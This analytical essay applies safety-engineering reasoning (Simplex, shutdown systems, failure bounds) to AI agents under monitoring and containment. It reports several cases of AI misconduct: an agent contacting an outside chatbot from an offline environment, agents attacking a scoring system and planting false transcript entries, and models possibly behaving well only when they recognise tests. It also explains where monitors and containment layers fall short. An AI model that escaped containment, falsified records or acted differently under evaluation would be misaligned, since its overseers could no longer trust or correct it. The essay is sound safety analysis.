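Simplex needs a back-up that can take over safely. This is the hard part for an aircraft, but a research agent, like a chemical process, can usually just stop. In November 2026 OpenAI described Control Room, a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs. For frontier research runs, output also stops if Control Room fails, as many industrial shutdown systems trip when they lose power.

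This part of the argument carries over well because the halt system is conventional software with a clear requirement, and engineers can test it as often as they like. Its delay matters more when many agents run together. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. If each issued a command every ten seconds, they would issue 35,000 commands in the 35 seconds between the order and the stop. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and may be unsafe if the agent is running a plant or is halfway through changing a hospital's records.

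Detection is much harder. On 20 September, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. At one command every ten seconds, that is enough time for around 900 commands, whereas the F-15's limiter acted after a tenth of a second.

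A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. By that rule, it seems the September run should have stopped much sooner, unless the system gave the alert a lower priority. OpenAI has since made the stop automatic when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human delay for that one violation.

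A trusted monitor in the Simplex sense has to be simple. A few lines of code can check whether an agent has opened a file outside its folder, contacted a forbidden address or spent more than its budget, but they can't detect a misleading email or sabotage in a change to a program. To catch these, OpenAI uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. This monitor is a collection of learned models, so nobody can assure it as ordinary software. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

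OpenAI has some evidence that its monitors work, from a test that replayed a small set of cases in which a model had misbehaved while staff were using it. A new monitoring system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI chose these cases because it already knew about them, so the test doesn't measure how many others went unnoticed.

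False alarms also limit what a monitor can do. If a monitor raised one false alarm for every 1,000 hours an agent ran, 10,000 agents running at once would produce ten an hour. Staff would either stop a lot of harmless work or start dismissing alerts quickly.

Models often write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. Lindsey worries that this written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

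One alternative is to translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools, but its interpretability team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could still be useful as an extra check, but a certifier would need to know how often they miss a problem and whether they fail on the same cases as the other monitors.

### Layers that the agent can probe

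Chemical companies can install a learned controller because a separate shutdown system protects the plant if the controller fails. OpenAI's research environment also has separate layers of protection. One restricts what the agent may do, another isolates its work from the underlying computers, and a third cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

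Multiplying the layers' failure rates, as engineers do for a chemical plant, is valid only if the event that tests the layers is unrelated to their weaknesses. High pressure in a vessel doesn't depend on which valve is faulty. But an agent looking for a way past the layers may try many approaches, and it can share what it finds.

Suppose that each agent has only a one in 1,000 chance of finding a particular gap. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds it is

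$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 70\%$$

and if they can communicate, all 1,200 can then use it. A pressure relief valve that sticks in one plant doesn't make the valves stick everywhere else.

OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continually try to break through the containment. This resembles the regular tests of an industrial shutdown function, which find faults that would otherwise stay hidden until the function had to act. Testing the shutdown function in the earlier example every week instead of every year would cut the share of time it is out of action from about 1% to about 0.02%. Continual testing of the containment should be just as good at catching a setting that someone changed by mistake. It offers much less assurance about a gap that the testing models can't find but a later, more capable model could.

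The argument is strongest where the protection is physical. A language model that adjusts the set points of a distillation column cannot change the pressure at which the relief valve opens. Designers can restrict the model's commands as they would any other learned controller's, but they also have to check whether it can reach the shutdown system indirectly, for example through an engineer's laptop or by persuading an operator to bypass a trip.

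### Counting failures when tests look like tests

Running a language model on many test tasks costs little, so testing is a practical way to show that it meets a moderate limit on failures. If a model completes 3,000 representative tasks without a serious error, its rate of serious errors is below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. That may be enough for sorting maintenance reports if a person reads the important ones.

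The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. The July agents began to influence each other within hours, so their failures were closer to one large event than to 700 separate ones. For the same reason, a thousand clean runs by isolated agents would not count as a thousand clean trials of a group of agents that can communicate.

It also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A fuel gauge can't detect that it is on a test bench, but a language model may recognise an artificial task. Suppose that a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share $q$ of them. If its failure rate in testing is $\lambda_{\text{test}}$, its failure rate in use could be as high as

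$$\lambda_{\text{use}} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{test}}}{1-q}$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the limit of one in 1,000 rises to one in 100 if the model recognises 90% of tests, and to one in ten if it recognises 99%. More tests of the same kind tighten the first limit but give no information about $q$. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation and warns that the company's models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

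Developers can look for signs of such awareness, or build tests from real tasks so that the tests are harder to recognise. They can also count failures during real use, as chemical plants count demands on a shutdown system. Counting failures works when someone notices them and they do limited harm.

### A component that works against its safeguards

The July agents studied the system that scored them, and METR concludes that most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how that system worked. Agents had also planted false entries in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined. By contrast, a fuel gauge does not investigate how engineers check it, and the F-15's network repeatedly ran into its limiter only because its learning rule kept pushing a command in one direction.

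The false entries were small trials that would have been easy to notice, aimed at an automated scorer. Greenblatt says the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A component can evidently work against its safeguards without being hostile to the people who run it. Anthropic attributes its own incidents partly to a similar willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

The possibility that an AI will cause harm deliberately matters much less for arguments that already assume the worst case. The proof behind Simplex covers every command the network could send, including a deliberately harmful one. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof whether the error is accidental or intended. Arguments that rely on failure frequencies carry over less well, because a component that searches for weaknesses doesn't fail at random.

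Rushby's bound for a monitored system is $M + F \times P$, where $F$ is the component's failure rate and $P$ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. In the earlier example, the component failed once in 1,000 hours and $F \times P$ was $10^{-7}$ per hour. If the component instead attempts a dangerous action every hour, $F \times P$ rises to $10^{-4}$. The bound remains valid, but an assessor can be 99.99% confident that a monitor is perfect only if the monitor is very simple, and a collection of AI investigators is not.

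The shared-failure term, $M$, also grows, because it now includes anything the monitor relies on that the component can alter. If a monitor reads a transcript that the agent can change, the monitor is no longer independent of the agent. The remedy is to keep the record where the agent cannot alter it, just as an autopilot cannot alter the flight recorder. METR saw no agent successfully alter the master copy of the transcripts in the period it examined.

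Even an accurate record is useful only if someone can read it. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on OpenAI's premises. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of computing. Their investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. Air accident investigators can normally interpret a flight recorder without relying on a system like the one they are investigating, and their inquiry would include the aircraft's protection systems.

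Anthropic's *Risk Report* attempts an argument for a component of this kind. It claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment were present throughout a model's behaviour. The second claim rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. Littlewood and Strigini showed that past successes are weak evidence about the next product, and the *Risk Report* itself warns that a model's relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.
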